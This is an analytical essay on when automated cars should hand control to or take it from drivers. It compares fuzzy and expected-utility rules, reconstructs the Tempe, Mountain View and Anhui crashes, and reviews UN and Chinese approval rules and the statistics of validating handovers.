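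The car would stop if it did not ask the question, for a loss of 10. Asking lowers the average loss to 7.0, because the car hands over after a correct answer and stops otherwise. But answering takes time and attention, which Feng counts against asking. If answering raised the risk of a crash after the handover by 0.45 percentage points, the question would have no net benefit. Feng's paper sets out a research agenda and does not test such a system. It cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt, but it is still unknown whether this improves takeovers.

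### Expected utility and fuzzy scores compared

Unlike a fuzzy membership, an estimate that a driver is 90% likely to be ready can be corrected using the car's records, provided that someone has defined "ready" independently.

*DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes adjusting the level of automation by how much of the driver's and the car's capacity is missing. The method is not based on fuzzy logic, but its scores, which run from 0 to 1, are still not probabilities. If the driver lacks 0.4 and the car lacks 0.5, the combined deficit is 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, which counts as enough capacity between them. But if both have trouble seeing a cyclist in the dark, adding up their capacities doesn't help either of them see the cyclist. Halin and colleagues assume perfect cooperation here and leave the risk model and the method for estimating the scores to future research.

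Missing evidence is easier to handle with probabilities. If the camera that counts blinks fails, the car skips the correction and keeps predicting. On a clear road, the estimated chance that the driver is aware then drifts towards 25%, so the car becomes less likely to hand over. Narayanan's reasoners need all three readings, and a designer would have to write an extra rule for each missing sensor. However, the drift comes from assumed numbers, which a car can't learn on the road because it never observes the driver's true state. In the simulation, Ríos Insua and colleagues gave the car the exact probabilities that generated the driver's behaviour, which a real car would not have.

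Value judgements are also easier to find in a table of utilities. On a clear road, an aware driver at top speed earns 0.5 points per cell and the automation earns 0.4, so a crash cancels the benefit of 1,000 cells of faster driving. Many people would think a crash should count for much more, and they can say how much more. In Narayanan's model, the same judgement is spread over the slopes of a dozen curves. But a designer can also hide value judgements in an expected-utility model by adding thresholds that don't follow from the utilities.

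Calculating expected utility also requires values for the utilities. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people in China to rate the gains and losses from decisions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. They weighted the ratings by how often the car's advice is right. In simulator experiments, drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best choice by these ratings, while drivers with less time tended to choose the cautious action whatever the car advised.

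The survey is a practical way to obtain utilities, but its 21-point scale has only ten steps on each side of zero, and the ends stand for extremes such as causing a death or saving a life. A death can therefore count as at most ten times as bad as the smallest loss on the scale. The survey also measures what drivers want, not what the people around them would accept.

Most drivers can understand a fuzzy rule, but few could follow the integral for ψ. Its result can still be simpler to explain than a fuzzy verdict: "The car stopped because the estimated chance that you were ready was only 80%, and it must be at least 91%." A regulator could ask for the evidence behind both percentages. Checking that evidence would take far more work than timing the UN regulation's ten seconds.

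Fuzzy rules also need much less data. A designer with no crash records can write a rule from experience, whereas a probability made up without data only looks more precise. An overconfident estimate can do harm. If the car estimates a 95% chance that the driver is ready and the true figure is 85%, it hands over at an expected cost of 15.9, when stopping would have a cost of 10. Such errors matter less when the output is a steering force or a gentle warning, so a fuzzy rule may be good enough there. Handing over is more final, which strengthens the case for estimating the probabilities, even roughly.

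### Later systems and what they were tested on

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, avoid utilities by checking forecasts against safety requirements. A neural network predicts a range of outcomes, and the monitor calculates by how much the best and worst of them meet or break the requirement. If a car must keep a 5-metre gap and the 90% forecast runs from 3 to 12 metres, the margin runs from −2 to +7 metres. The designer no longer has to assign a utility to a crash, but choosing a 90% forecast rather than a 99% one is a similar judgement. The team tested the method mainly on simulated diabetes patients, and also on driving in the CARLA simulator.

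Other researchers let the software learn when to change modes. Latoškinas's *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving* compared a learned policy with a hand-made decision tree on a million simulated driver requests. Neither made an unsafe change, but the simulation allowed changes only to automation levels it had already classed as safe. The tree satisfied every request without an uncomfortable change. The learned policy failed to satisfy two requests and made 14 uncomfortable changes, though it was generally more efficient.

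Another approach is to adapt the notice period. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 people take over in a simulator with 7 seconds' notice and asked how much time they would have liked. They used the answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' preferences was 13% lower than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But no driver has yet tried the rule, and it gives 9.25 seconds to a driver predicted to need 2.9 and only 8.4 to one predicted to need 3.1.

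The most thoroughly tested learned system, *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025), decides when the car should take over from the driver. A neural network generates 15 predictions of what the driver will do next, and if more than half of them leave the track or hit an obstacle, the car gradually takes control. Fan and Kennedy tested the system in a simple racing game and on a small race car tracked by motion-capture cameras. The car stayed on the track and clear of obstacles in 93% of interventions in the game and 87% on the real track. In the game, switching control immediately succeeded in 89% of cases but was much jerkier, and averaging the driver's and the car's commands succeeded in only 76%.

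These rates cover only the occasions when the system intervened. A needless intervention counts as a success if the car stays on the track, and a crash without an intervention isn't counted. The main cause of failure was intervening too late on sharp bends.

The threshold of one half may be part of the reason. If *N* is the harm from a needless intervention, *C* is the harm from a crash, and interventions always work, the car should intervene once the chance of a crash exceeds *N*/(*N* + *C*). A threshold of one half makes sense only if the two harms are equal. If a crash is 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 1%. Fifteen samples can't measure a chance that small, since even one bad sample makes the estimate 7%. Fan and Kennedy report consistent results for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, but these are all far above the values a road car would need.

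## Crashes in which the driver had seconds or less

Crash investigators can often reconstruct the last seconds before an impact from the car's data. The same data can show what a risk rule would have decided. The three crashes in this section happened in Tempe, Arizona, and Mountain View, California, in March 2018, and in Anhui, China, in March 2025. The Tempe car was a test vehicle with a paid safety operator, and the other two had Level 2 systems, so in each case a human was responsible for watching the road throughout. The crashes therefore provide considerable evidence about what software can miss, but little about Level 3 drivers, who are allowed to look away from the road.

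All three cars were already driving themselves. In Narayanan's model, a verdict of 6 or more would mean the car should have control, and a verdict below 5 would meet the condition for hand-back. The cars didn't record his risk scores, so the distance and lane readings below are estimates. Any obstacle in the car's predicted path also counts here as a "vehicle in front", which favors the model.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

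On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
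|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
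| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to act during the pause, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

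The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when it recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance from 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) takes a deceleration of 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s². Police tests found that the car could brake at 9.0 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking could, in theory, just have stopped it in time. But Uber's software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own, lower limit. Without the pause, the car would still have hit her, at about 35 mph instead of 39.

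Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted nothing in the car's path. All three of Narayanan's readings would have been mostly low risk, giving a verdict of about 4.7. At 1.2 seconds the distance reading would have jumped to 10, but the lane reading would have stayed low, so neither principle would have fired and the verdict would have been the default of 5.5. The repaired rules do worse, giving about 4.7 even at 1.2 seconds, because they require two high risks and 43 mph counts as low risk to degree 0.92. That speed curve makes little sense for a car about to hit a pedestrian, though it may be reasonable for following traffic on a motorway.

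The Fuzzy Safety Model would have failed at its sideways check. For most of the approach, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still or travel along the next lane. Either prediction gives a sideways speed of 0, so the model wouldn't have braked. If the software had tracked her correctly, CFS would have risen above 0 at 65 metres, about 3.4 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop.

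The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about a second left, before the alert sounded. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. If she had needed about 3 seconds again, an alert at first detection might have been just early enough, while one 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late. But at first detection the software had registered only a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that alerted its operator to every such object would do so constantly.

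### Mountain View: centred between the wrong lines

Five days later, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was approaching a left-hand exit on a motorway in Mountain View. Between the exit lane and the main road was a gore, a widening triangle of paved ground not meant for traffic, with a concrete barrier at its far end.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives this sequence:

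| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 25 metres behind it |
| 5.9 | Steered left towards the gore, 171 metres from the barrier |
| 3.9 | Drove down the middle of the gore, no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and began to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 | Hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

The car was speeding up because the driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph. It gave no alert during these ten seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered. He died in hospital. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. Narayanan, writing a year before the board finished its investigation, wonders why the driver didn't respond to warning sounds. The car had given hands-off warnings earlier in the trip, but none as it approached the barrier.

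Two safeguards failed to warn the driver. Tesla's collision warning was designed to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. The hands-off warning was too slow, because when the car was following another on a divided motorway, it started only after three minutes without detectable force on the steering wheel.

The investigators couldn't establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly stopped tracking the car's lane, or had detected a stronger line on the left. The line on the right side of the gore was worn.

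While the Tesla was close behind the other vehicle, its distance reading would have been high and its lane reading low, which gives a risk score of 5.5 under Narayanan's rules and about 5.9 under the repaired ones. Once the car was in the gore, it recognised nothing ahead and was centred between two white lines, so both sets of rules give 4.7. The score would have fallen as the car left its lane and drove towards a concrete barrier, and the lower score would have met the condition for returning control.

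Again, better perception would have changed the answer. If the software had recognised the crash cushion as a stationary obstacle, CFS would have been about 0.07 at 3.9 seconds. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes harder than the comfortable 4 m/s² whenever CFS is above 0, so it would have braked at about 4.1 m/s² instead of accelerating.

There is unusually direct evidence that a human could have prevented this crash, because the same driver seems to have corrected a similar steering error twice before. The car's data show that it steered left in what appears to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again.

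A takeover request when the car steered left would have given the driver 5.9 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time in the literature. But to send that request, the car would have had to detect that it was leaving its lane, and if it had detected that, it could also have stayed in the lane.

Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state hadn't replaced it. The NTSB found that the driver would most likely have lived if the cushion had been working.

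### Anhui: two to four seconds' warning

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui with the company's Navigate on Autopilot system switched on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite side of the road. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and three university students died, according to the journalist Shen.

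Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. China EV Home reports the clock times and Carscoops the driver's inputs.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left by 22 degrees and applies 31% brake pressure |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the concrete at about 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The timeline comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how the public understood the crash. The company gave its data to the police, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025), and Shen reported that the city of Tongling had set up a special investigation team.

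Taking over within about a second is fast by the standards of any simulator study. The driver then had one to three seconds to understand a closed lane, a diversion and a barrier in the dark. Fortune (2025) reported that the car had warned the driver earlier in the trip about not holding the wheel, so the driver may not have been watching closely.

The speeds allow a rough estimate of whether braking could have prevented the crash. The car lost 19 km/h in two to four seconds, an average deceleration of only 1.3 to 2.6 m/s². It covered about 59 metres if the interval was two seconds and 118 metres if it was four. An emergency stop at 7 m/s² from 116 km/h takes 74 metres. Braking that hard immediately at the warning would have avoided the crash in the four-second case, but in the two-second case the car would still have hit the barrier at about 52 km/h. Xiaomi's timeline isn't precise enough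 to establish which case occurred.

According to EVMagz, the car in this crash was the standard model, which has no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but working lidar did not prevent the Tempe crash.

Before the warning, the inputs to a fuzzy rule would have been a clear road, a centred car and a speed of 72 mph, giving an output of 4.7. After the warning, Narayanan's rules give 5.5 and the repaired rules give 6.4, since distance and speed are now both high risk. This is the only one of the three crashes in which any version of the rules would have assigned control to the car, and it would have done so two to four seconds before impact, as the driver was taking over. That would have helped only if the car had then braked much harder than the driver did.

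### A risk score inherits the errors of perception

The table collects the verdicts. "High" and "low" refer to the estimated risk readings based on what each car had detected.

| Crash and seconds before impact | Distance | Lane | Speed (mph) | Narayanan's rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2.5 | low | low | 45 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Tempe, 1.2 | high | low | 43 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Mountain View, 6 | high | low | 65 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
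| Mountain View, 3.9 | low | low | 62 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Anhui, before the warning | low | low | 72 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Anhui, 2 to 4 | high | low | 72 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

The lane reading is low in every row, although one of these cars had left its lane and another was in a closed lane. Changing the curves or the threshold wouldn't help much, because the readings were already wrong or late when they reached the rules.

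Narayanan cites the Tempe crash in arguing that cars should have an ethical sense, but Uber's software never identified a pedestrian to protect.

Expected utility depends on perception as much as a fuzzy score does. If the software wrongly places the car in the centre of an open lane, it will estimate a very low chance of a crash, and multiplying that chance by the harm does not correct the error. The probability is conditional on the software's model of the road, and at Tempe that model left out people who cross between junctions.

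A designer can partly address this by making the software's uncertainty an input to the rules. The Tempe software changed its classification at least five times in 4.4 seconds, a sign that it had not identified what was ahead. A rule could treat an object near the car's path as high risk, and slow the car, until the classification settles. This would cause more needless braking, which Uber had been trying to avoid. It also wouldn't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong reading, as may have happened once the Tesla had settled between the lines of the gore.

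The Volvo had come from the factory with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding her in 17 versions and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Still, it suggests that a simple braking system might have saved her without any decision about who should drive.

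The second system has to be able to detect what the first one misses, though. The Tesla's emergency braking was on throughout, but it relied on some of the same sensors as Autopilot and wasn't built to recognise the object in front of the car.

### What regulators and companies changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it limited its cars to 25 mph and put two people in each. A camera set off a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber had also removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original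 moment of impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause at Tempe, and listed Uber's poor oversight and Arizona's lax supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked Arizona to approve test programmes in advance, including their plans for dealing with inattentive operators. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to make developers' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process.

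After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop standards for monitoring drivers in Level 2 cars and then require such monitoring. The board considered force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention. It also wanted collision-warning tests to include roadside barriers and other common obstacles, and called NHTSA's approach of waiting for problems to occur "misguided". The board had already recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and it now rated the company's response unacceptable.

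In June 2018, Tesla changed its software to immediately alert a driver with no hands on the wheel if the car detected unusual lane lines, or found no valid lane when there was no vehicle ahead to follow. Alerting the driver when lane detection is uncertain is the right idea. The board couldn't tell whether the change would have prevented the crash, and it might not have if the software had classified the gore as an ordinary lane. California painted chevrons across the gore in July, but Tesla told investigators that these wouldn't have affected the steering with the software installed at the time.

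The Anhui crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

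## The evidence a takeover rule needs before it is trusted

The investigators at Tempe and Mountain View found weaknesses in software that was already on public roads. Approval authorities try to find such weaknesses earlier. UN Regulation 157 and a Chinese standard that takes effect in July 2027 both combine physical tests with an inspection of the manufacturer's safety work.

### An audit, a test track and sixteen hours of road

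Approval under the March 2023 text of UN Regulation 157 starts with an audit. The manufacturer lists every input to the system and explains how each affects the car's behaviour, which for a fuzzy rule would in effect mean disclosing the membership curves. The manufacturer also lists the kinds of situation that lead to a takeover request, explains how it chose the criteria for judging whether the driver is available, and provides evidence for its measure of attentiveness. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's hazard analysis and simulates a fault in at least one component.

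The system must be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more overall risk than "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" poses. The manufacturer has to show this for each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall, so very safe lane keeping can't make up for dangerous takeovers. But the passage on how to show it compares the car only with manually driven vehicles, a group that includes cars with drunk and exhausted drivers. An auditor who used this looser comparison could approve a car that is more dangerous than a carefully driven one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, uses the looser comparison to define unreasonable risk.

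In the track tests, which come next, the authority chooses the speeds, obstacles and road curvature so that a manufacturer can't prepare for one known test. Testers may create faults artificially or bring the car to the limits of its operational design domain, such as difficult environmental conditions. The manufacturer must demonstrate the following functions, which the authority verifies during the track and road tests.

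| Subject | What the authority checks |
|---|---|
| Takeover request | The car makes one for planned and unplanned events, after a failure or a collision, and when the driver unfastens the belt or leaves the seat; the warning escalates |
| Unresponsive driver | The minimum risk manoeuvre follows the request and ends only when the driver takes over or the car has stopped; the driver can't then reactivate the system |
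| Driver's state | The criteria for availability and attentiveness work |
| Driver's controls | The driver can override the system or switch it off, but not by accident |

In one track test for false alarms, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The authority assesses some other cases only if it considers this justified, and a simulation or suitable documents can be enough. These cases include a fork in the motorway and faded lane markings, which were both present at Mountain View.

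The final tests take place in ordinary traffic. The tester must override the system with the steering wheel, the brake and the accelerator. Roadworks, closed lanes, tunnels, toll stations and the end of the motorway are only recommended scenarios, although they are among the most likely causes of a takeover request. If some of them don't occur within 16 hours, the manufacturer can supply results from its own tests. Once the car has encountered all the mandatory scenarios, the test can end after five hours in heavy congestion and ten in free-flowing traffic, or after 16 hours in total.

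All these checks concern the car, and none requires a person who is new to the system to look up from a film and take over. The regulation mentions "testing with real end users" only as one example of the validation a manufacturer might choose. Discussing the UN's newer rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argued that showing a vehicle can perform a driving task doesn't show that everyday drivers will know how to operate the system safely.

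### China's mandatory standard

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it in August, and Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reprints the announcement. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new models. Models that already have approval get another year, according to Beike Finance's *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026), a report on the final draft.

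Approval has three parts. Inspectors first check whether the company can manage safety from design until after the sale. They then check whether the product's safety file is complete and robust. Finally, an independent laboratory runs confirmatory tests on a track, on the road and in simulation. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, which excludes a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers.

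A Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is able to take over. Sun Hang, an engineer who drafted the standard, told the journalist Tang Shining (2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*) that the car must check the seat and the belt, and judge the driver's ability by at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, at least once every 30 seconds. These checks are close to the UN's availability test, which a driver absorbed in a film can pass.

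If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't respond, the car is meant to stop at the side of the road, out of traffic. This is stricter than Regulation 157, which lets slower systems stop in their lane, and harder to carry out, since the car may have to change lanes with a failing sensor.

The final draft also required manufacturers to explain publicly how the system behaves when a collision is unavoidable. A company that programmed its cars to weigh a pedestrian's age, as in Narayanan's swerve dilemma, would therefore have to disclose that.

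The ministry describes the standard as more detailed than the UN's new global regulation, with a uniform set of test scenarios. According to Sun, these include electric bicycles, which are common on Chinese roads. Uniform scenarios make cars easier to compare, but they also make it easier for a manufacturer to tune its software to the test. The safety file and the road tests help protect against this.

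In Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), the industry researcher Ji Xuehong says that under the standard, the driver becomes responsible if they haven't taken over within ten seconds of the prompt. The ministry's announcement contains no such rule. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in September leaves compensation for crashes to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and lets courts order manufacturers to produce complete driving records. If Ji's reading prevailed, the driver's deadline would protect the manufacturer, as Elish warned.

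### Hazards without faults

Engineers traditionally look for faults, such as a broken sensor or a short circuit, which the international standard ISO 26262 covers. A system can also be dangerous when every part works as intended. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Regulation 157 requires its auditors to be competent in both standards.

ISO 21448 distinguishes a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design, from the triggering condition that makes it dangerous. At Mountain View, the triggering condition was probably a worn line, and the insufficiency was software that could misidentify the gore as a lane. New components of the same design would not have prevented the crash. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be driving well.

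Narayanan's model has an insufficiency of this kind. It outputs 5.5 for a tailgating driver because no rule applies, and a test for software faults would not detect the problem.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can redesign the system to handle a known hazard or stop it from operating where that hazard occurs, but they have to search for unknown hazards. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, SHEITC, applies this approach in its rules for automated vehicles, which require the developer to look for weaknesses in perception, decision-making and control, and for foreseeable misuse by passengers and by the person who takes over in an emergency. Possible remedies include restricting when the system can be switched on, lowering its speed and stopping the car.

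No search can prove that the list of hazards is complete, so a developer also needs evidence about how often the whole system fails.

### Seven steps for a fuzzy rule

Neither regime has a procedure specifically for fuzzy rules, but their requirements suggest a sensible order of work. The rule should pass the cheap tests before ordinary drivers and other road users are exposed to it.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
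|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the inputs with independent measurements | How large the sensor errors are in rain, glare and darkness | Whether the rule uses the inputs sensibly |
| 2. Search the rule base for gaps, conflicts and reversals | Whether every reading gets the intended verdict | Whether the intended verdict is right |
| 3. Vary the curves and thresholds | Which decisions depend on a debatable number | Which number is right |
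| 4. Replay recorded traffic | Missed dangers and needless interventions | How drivers would have responded |
| 5. Run simulator trials | How different kinds of driver respond | How they respond in real danger, or after months of use |
| 6. Supervise the system on the road | How it copes with real sensors and traffic | Rare failures and untrained drivers |
| 7. Monitor the cars after release | Rare failures | How to protect the people who suffer the first ones |

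Narayanan's model can't yet pass the first step, because its distance and lane scores aren't defined in metres. Other fuzzy models have passed that step but not all the later ones. *A Fuzzy logic, risk-based autonomous vehicle control approach* (2018) describes a car that estimates the risk of a collision and slows down or stops. The car recognised possible collisions and reduced the risk, but only in simulation, and it had no driver to hand control to.

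The first step matters because small measurement errors can have large effects. Suppose a car intervenes when CFS, the more urgent metric in the UN's fuzzy braking model, rises above 0. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car intervenes at 20 metres. If the radar reads 9 m/s, the calculated safe distance falls to 0.75 × 9 + 9²/8 = 16.9 metres, so the car intervenes later. In the model, it needs 18.1 metres to avoid the collision, so the 1 m/s error causes a crash where an accurate reading would have led to a near miss.

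The comparison has to use separate instruments, such as precise positioning equipment on both cars, because the self-driving car's own log won't include an obstacle that its sensors missed.

In the second step, a program can check a dense grid of readings. This would have immediately shown that half of Narayanan's input space has no rule.

For the fourth step, the recordings should include crashes and plenty of uneventful driving as well as near-crashes like those Olleja and colleagues used. Developers should also set some recordings aside until they have finalized the curves, because a threshold tuned on 38 cases will tend to look good on those 38. Replay also can't show what would have happened after the rule acted, because the recording shows the drive without the rule's action.

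The simulator trials need old and young drivers, first-time users, and people who are sleepy or on medication, as far as this is ethical. If a driver never responds, researchers should record that as an outcome rather than exclude the driver as a technical problem. The trials should also include unnecessary interventions, to see whether drivers resist the car or stop trusting it.

On the road, the rule can first record its decisions without affecting the car, as in Narayanan's zero coupling. Trained operators can then supervise it while it has control.

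### Which numbers decide the verdict

Sensitivity analysis, the third step, means changing a model's numbers and seeing which results change. The repaired version of Narayanan's rules, for example, favours intervention when at least two of the three risks are high. If the car is in the middle of the lane and almost touching the vehicle ahead, distance is fully high risk and lane position is fully low risk, so the decision depends on speed. The table gives the lowest speed at which the car takes control.

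| Change to the model | Car takes control from |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 mph |
| Act at a verdict of 5.8 instead of 6 | 63.7 mph |
| Act at 6.2 instead of 6 | 67.1 mph |
| Keep the higher output curve instead of adding the two | 62.6 mph |
| Speed curves slope from 30 to 70 mph instead of 40 to 80 | 55.5 mph |
| Speed curves slope from 50 to 90 mph | 75.5 mph |

The speed curves matter most here. Shifting them by 10 mph shifts the decision by the same amount, while raising the verdict threshold from 5.8 to 6.2 shifts it by only 3.4 mph. A designer with limited time should therefore look for evidence about the speed curves before debating whether to act at 5.8 or 6. Changing how the software merges the output curves also shifts the decision by about 3 mph, although the rules don't mention this choice.

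For this driver at 60 mph, the verdict reverses only if the speed curves move down, and at 70 mph only if they move up. At 90 mph, none of the changes affects it. This makes the analysis useful to people who aren't engineers, because they only have to agree on what should happen to drivers between about 55 and 75 mph, not on every number.

Changing one number at a time can miss combined effects, so a fuller analysis would test many random combinations of values from their plausible ranges and report how often the verdict changes in each recorded situation. People could then review the unstable cases individually. A stable verdict can still be wrong. In the last seconds at Mountain View, the verdict would have been low with any of these settings.

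### How many handovers are enough

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than 1 handover in 10,000 fails. It must first define failure, for instance as a crash within 30 seconds of the takeover request. It then records *n* independent handovers, none of which fails.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

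(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −3.00.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 handovers without a failure. Each failure raises the number:

| Failures observed | Handovers needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

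The manufacturer has to set the length of the test beforehand. If it keeps extending the test after each failure until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Published experiments are far smaller than this. Even if all 113 drivers studied by Schnebelen and colleagues had avoided a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate would have been 2.6%. Sixteen hours on the road under Regulation 157 without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once every five hours. Approval therefore depends mostly on the manufacturer's own evidence and on how well the auditors examine it.

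A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 handovers without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The handovers must be independent, and repeated trials with the same person aren't. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, 30 drivers made 18 takeovers each. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between the results for any one driver, those 540 takeovers would provide about as much evidence as 540/(1 + 17 × 0.3) = 89 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.4% instead of 0.6%. The conditions must also match real use, because thirty thousand calm handovers before motorway exits would provide little evidence about sudden ones at roadworks.

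Testing the parts separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose drivers respond in time to all 150 takeover requests in one test, which puts the rate of failure to respond below 2%, and 600 minimum risk manoeuvres in another test produce no crashes, which puts the crash rate per manoeuvre below 0.5%. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000, after 750 trials instead of 30,000.

This shortcut works only if the stops take place in the conditions in which drivers fail to respond, because thick fog could both delay the driver and hide the stationary car from the traffic behind. Each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product may be only 90%. Crashes after a timely takeover, the main problem in Schnebelen's experiment, need a separate limit because the calculation omits them.

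A more radical way to avoid the burden is to hand over control only when the car is stopped. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill. This suits a shuttle or a car that parks itself, but on a motorway the car would have to be able to reach a safe stopping place every time it needed to hand over.

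### When simulated handovers count

A computer can run 30,000 simulated handovers overnight, but the bound of 3/*n* applies only to the simulated drivers. Suppose every simulated driver is awake, but 1 real driver in 1,000 is asleep when the request comes and therefore crashes. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if a million simulated handovers succeed. More runs reduce the random error but don't correct errors in the model.

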